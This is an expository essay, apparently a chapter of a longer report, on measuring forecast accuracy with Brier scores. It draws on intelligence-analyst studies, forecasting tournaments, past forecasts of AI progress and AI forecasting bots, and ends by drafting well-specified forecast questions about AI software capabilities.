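It takes many forecasts to judge whether a forecaster's 60 percent estimates are good. About sixty of every hundred events given that probability should happen, but a single event is consistent with the forecast whether it happens or not. Few intelligence agencies score their forecasts this way. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) suggest that this is because analysts rarely state probabilities as numbers, their offices do not routinely record what happened afterwards, and some officials may worry about what the scores would show.

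### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Discrimination is how well a forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, someone who forecasts a 30 percent chance every day is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so the forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

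The Brier score reflects both qualities:

B = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

N is the number of forecasts, f is each stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and anyone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. A forecaster gains nothing on average by exaggerating. Someone who rightly believes an event has a 70 percent chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, but 0.30 by claiming certainty.

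Suppose Ada and Ben each forecast the same ten events in AI, and six of them happen.

| | Ben | Ada |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 60% for all ten | 80% for five, 20% for the other five |
| Events that happened | 6 of 10 | 5 of the first five, 1 of the others |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0 | 0.02 |
| Discrimination (higher is better) | 0 | 0.16 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.10 |

The Brier score equals the uncertainty of the events, minus discrimination, plus calibration error. The uncertainty here is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which is also the score for forecasting the overall rate every time, as Ben did. Ada scored 0.24 − 0.16 + 0.02 = 0.10, much better than Ben, even though she was slightly underconfident, since all the events she put at 80 percent happened.

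### Canadian analysts

Alan Barnes ran a division of Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa. According to the behavioural scientist David Mandel, writing in Policy Options, the division assigned a number to each of its probability terms, such as 10 percent for "very unlikely". It kept the numbers but showed readers only the words, and Barnes tracked the outcomes. He and Mandel then scored 1,514 forecasts from 2005 to 2011.

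About 94 percent of the forecasts were on the right side of 50 percent. The Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for always forecasting the overall rate at which events happened. Given one event that happened and one that did not, senior analysts would have rated the first more likely about 95 percent of the time, and junior analysts about 91 percent.

Like Ada, the analysts were underconfident, especially on difficult and important questions. Mandel thinks they were cautious because they would have to answer for mistakes. Moving the forecasts away from 50 percent, for example from 75 to 90, cut the typical calibration error from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. But Mandel and Barnes chose this correction using the same forecasts they tested it on, so it would probably help less with new ones. It also turned 90 percent into 100, which treats a likely event as certain.

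The high scores might mean that the questions were easy, since two particular countries will seldom start a war in the next six months. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, tested this with a larger set of 3,622 forecasts. The analysts did as well on their reports' key judgments as on the rest, which is evidence against easy questions as the explanation. However, 1,609 forecasts were worded too vaguely to score. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, found that much of the accuracy is lost if readers rely on their own interpretations of the probability terms.

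These studies show that intelligence analysts can forecast political events well. They are weaker evidence about technical intelligence, and they began with a single division whose manager cared enough about accuracy to measure it.

### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, ran a tournament on forecasting world events. The forecasts in the study of rounding came from this tournament. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Don Moore, won so clearly that IARPA dropped the rival teams after two years.

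The project randomly assigned its volunteers to different conditions to measure which ones improved accuracy. About an hour of training in probability and common biases improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent in each of the four years. In the first year, people working in teams were 23 percent more accurate than people working alone. Each year the project picked the top 2 percent of its forecasters, called them superforecasters and put them in teams with each other.

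Combining forecasts helped further. The project gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then moved the average away from 50 percent. The last step makes sense if forecasters know different things, because their combined evidence is stronger than any one person's. If three people start at 50 percent and each finds independent evidence that justifies 70 percent, their combined evidence justifies about 93 percent.

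In a comparison with more than 2,400 participants and 261 questions, prediction markets, where people trade on what will happen, beat a simple average of the volunteers' forecasts. But once the project had weighted and adjusted the teams' forecasts, those forecasts beat the markets.

### The agencies' own prediction market

The US intelligence agencies also have a prediction market on a classified network. In 2018 Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner reported that the market was more accurate than ordinary intelligence reports. The reports did not state usable probabilities for the questions, so five analysts read them and estimated the probability each one implied. The analysts had already forecast the same questions themselves.

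Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, reanalysed the data and found these Brier scores:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecasts, before seeing the report | 0.194 |
| Readers' estimates of what the report implied | 0.252 |
| Readers' own forecasts, updated at the end | 0.150 |

Individual readers did about as well as the market, so the wisdom of crowds cannot explain the market's advantage over the reports. When readers estimated what the reports implied, they may have partly relied on their own opinions, since those who forecast badly also tended to attribute inaccurate forecasts to the reports. The study therefore does not establish that the market was better than the reports. Mandel proposes giving the same questions directly to market traders and to analysts working in the usual way.

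The Senate's intelligence bill for 2027 would bar employees and contractors from taking part in prediction markets on matters about which their jobs gave them nonpublic information, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee. The ban would continue for two years after they left. For instance, an official who had seen classified tests of an unreleased AI model could not bet on its release date.

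It is unclear from the committee's explanation whether the ban covers the agencies' own market. Even if the ban does cover it, agencies could still score their forecasts internally, because the Canadian division needed only a record of its forecasts and outcomes to do so. The analytic standards in the same bill mostly govern how analysts reason and present their work, so an agency could follow them all without learning how often the events it called "likely" happened.

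### The record on AI

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 experts and superforecasters about dangers to humanity and about nearer-term events, including AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to results that AI later achieved.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
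| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If these are scored as four yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters' Brier score was about 0.82 and the experts' 0.58. Answering 50 percent each time would have scored 0.25.

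The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate.

Later forecasts of AI were also too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months tended to take 6 to 18 months.

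| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher, surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

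Both of Todd's forecasts in the table were more optimistic than most. He scored himself on few questions, but the misses are too large to depend on how he counted. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

Forecasts for a single year have sometimes been much more accurate. In a survey about 2025 that Epoch AI examined, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the median was 60 percent and the result was 72.6. The largest error was on the hacking test Cybench, where the median was 20 points too low. Most of the errors were again underestimates, but the forecasts were accurate enough to use for planning a year ahead.

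### Why political skill may not carry over

Good political forecasters start from how often similar events have happened and adjust cautiously. This works because most governments survive the year and most crises don't become wars. On the forecasting site Metaculus, around 70 percent of questions end in "no". But when an AI ability doubles every few months, assuming that little will change can be very risky.

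A small error in the estimated pace also grows quickly. A quantity that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, while one that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold. After two years, the faster trend is about six times as high as the slower one.

In April 2026, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute forecast METR's time horizon at 80 percent success instead of the usual 50. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the record was 1.5 hours when the survey began. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The horizon would reach 3.4 hours if it doubled every seven months, METR's original estimate of the trend, and 6.4 hours if it doubled every four months. The panel's medians therefore fit a pace that models had already been exceeding. On 8 May, before the survey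 closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

The median expert on the same panel expected the 80 percent horizon to reach 8 hours by 2030, but it may have done so already. If leading models now have a 50 percent horizon of about 40 hours, and success falls with task length as in the earlier examples, their 80 percent horizon is about 8 hours.

When asked again about AI's impact by 2040, superforecasters raised their forecasts about twice as much as experts did. Their median date for the 8-hour horizon was 2028, two years earlier than the experts'. Their past errors on AI are therefore a poor reason to ignore their current forecasts.

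### Extending the trend

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and one extending the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than its typical member's and perhaps slightly more accurate than the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow changes. Even so, an analyst forecasting AI should first write down what the trend implies and then give a reason for any departure from it.

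Choosing a trend still requires judgment. In late 2024 the best FrontierMath score was 2 percent. It jumped to 24 percent when OpenAI announced its o3 model, and reached about 41 percent by the end of 2025. Because scores cannot rise above 100 percent, extending the odds of solving a problem works better than extending the percentage itself. A trend starting from 24 percent gave a forecast of about 55 percent by the end of September 2026, while one starting from 2 percent gave about 91 percent.

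The actual figure was 94 percent, but an analyst in January 2026 could have defended either starting point. Part of the rise probably came from Epoch correcting faulty problems in June. Todd's forecast of 32 percent was too low even without the correction, because models had already passed that score on the old version.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he placed many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also did not fully appreciate that a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected for both.

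### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as very good human forecasters on ordinary short-term questions. Metaculus compares a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots with ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. On a yes-or-no question, a 20-point lead means giving about 22 percent more probability to the actual outcome, while a 0.26-point lead means about 0.3 percent more, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

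In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several AI systems statistically tied with superforecasters on the institute's own test. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the comparison in *Not So Fast*. The company points out that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and that the superforecasters had worked mostly alone, without the discussion and updating they normally rely on. It also suspects that some AI systems largely copy market prices. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

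These are good objections to that test, but they apply much less to Metaculus's comparison. Its professionals answered new questions, could discuss them with one another, and kept their forecasts hidden from the bots.

Bots have also done well in open competition. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated in July that AI was about six months from matching the best human forecasters. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that in September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest, for the first time. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) abandoned his earlier view that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, though he now works with an AI forecasting company.

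A larger group of bots is not necessarily better. A team of all 274 bots in the summer contest finished about 12 points behind the professionals and did far worse than the ten best bots. An office that uses forecasts from AI systems should therefore select the systems by their past accuracy before averaging their forecasts.

Many questions in these contests are settled within weeks or months, so they are weak evidence of whether an AI can forecast AI progress two years ahead. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, adds that researchers still need to find out how well AI handles conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

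### What scores cannot settle

Telling two good forecasters apart takes a lot of questions. Suppose each event in a set has an 80 percent chance of happening. One forecaster correctly says 80 percent every time, and another says 70. The first forecaster's Brier score is better by only 0.01 on average, and it takes about 250 independent questions for that difference to reach twice its standard error. Sarma and colleagues write that the field lacks enough resolved forecasts to judge how well calibrated people are about advanced AI.

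The outcomes of AI forecasting questions are also seldom independent. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten benchmarks a 30 percent chance of reaching a certain score, and all ten do. If the results were independent, this would happen about six times in a million, and the forecasts would almost certainly be bad. If all ten depended on whether one trend continued, it would happen 30 percent of the time. The superforecasters' four misses in 2022 largely shared a cause, so they are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than four independent misses would be.

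Forecasts of rare events are even harder to score. If one forecaster gives a 1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe each year and another gives 0.1 percent, the chance of 20 years without one is 82 percent under the first forecast and 98 percent under the second, so 20 such years would only slightly favour the second forecaster. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions was unrelated to their views of long-term risks, so it did not help in deciding whose warnings to trust.

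Vague questions cause trouble at every stage. The outcomes of about 20 percent of the Canadian division's numerical forecasts were ambiguous. In the study of the American market, 28 of the 99 questions failed what Tetlock calls the clairvoyance test, which a question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without first asking what it meant. In one survey, AI researchers put the arrival of machines that outperform people at every task at 2047 and the full automation of labour at 2116, though the two may sound like much the same event.

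The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct a report that presented panelists' answers as the probability of each description of AI progress. The question had actually asked what share of the panel would later choose each description. A panelist certain that a quarter of the panel would choose "rapid progress" would answer 25 percent, even if they believed it had no chance of winning the vote.

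### Repairing the example question

The example question fails the clairvoyance test because it doesn't specify which projects to use or what counts as finishing one. The 60 percent judgment in the section on probability included most of these details, but some problems remain.

The most serious problem is that outside testers may never see the model that would make a forecast true, and the forecast may not say how to score it if nobody publishes a report. If a missing report counts as a no, an analyst who gave 60 percent to something that did happen would get a Brier score of 0.36 instead of 0.16 (lower is better) because a company kept the result secret. If a missing report voids the forecast, the remaining cases will be unrepresentative, because developers are more likely to allow tests they expect to pass.

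The judging also needs some human work. The engineers who judge the code are not meant to know who wrote it, but they will if every project comes from an AI. Having people complete all 50 projects would take about 8,000 hours, or $800,000 at $100 an hour. Having them complete ten would cost $160,000 and would also check the estimated lengths. It seems best to ask two questions:

The first forecast question is whether at least one of three public models available by 31 December 2027 will complete 25 or more of 50 new software projects. A tester named in advance picks the models and keeps the projects secret. Before the test, three engineers estimate that each project would take a skilled person 120 to 200 hours. Each model gets one attempt per project, without human help, at a cost of no more than an engineer's pay. People also complete ten of the projects, and judges see their work mixed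 with the models' work. The tester publishes the results by 30 June 2028. If there is no test, the first forecast is void. The second question is whether the same tester will report by 30 June 2028 that an internal model trained by 31 December 2027 passed the same test. If there is no report, the answer is no.

Setting money aside in advance would make the first question much less likely to be voided. Forecasters should also predict how many projects the best model will complete, because a model can pass by luck. A model that completes 40 percent of such projects in the long run has about a 10 percent chance of completing at least 25 of 50.

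The new questions need new probabilities. In the calculation behind the 60 percent judgment, two of the four dates fall in September 2027. Public models are assumed to be four months behind, which moves those dates to January 2028, just after the deadline. If that lowers the chances for those two dates from 55 to 40 percent, and the chances for the other two fall slightly, the probability for the first question is about 50 percent. If there is a 60 percent chance that an internal model could pass, and a one-in-three chance that its developer would then let an outsider test it and publish the result, the probability for the second question is 20 percent. Both figures are illustrative.

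An analyst can start scoring forecasts before 2028, because the five warning signs in the previous section have deadlines between April and September 2027. The probabilities given there imply a forecast for each sign. For example, they imply a 44 percent chance that METR will report a 90-hour horizon (0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20%). The forecasts for the other four signs, in the order listed there, are 26, 48, 22 and 22 percent.
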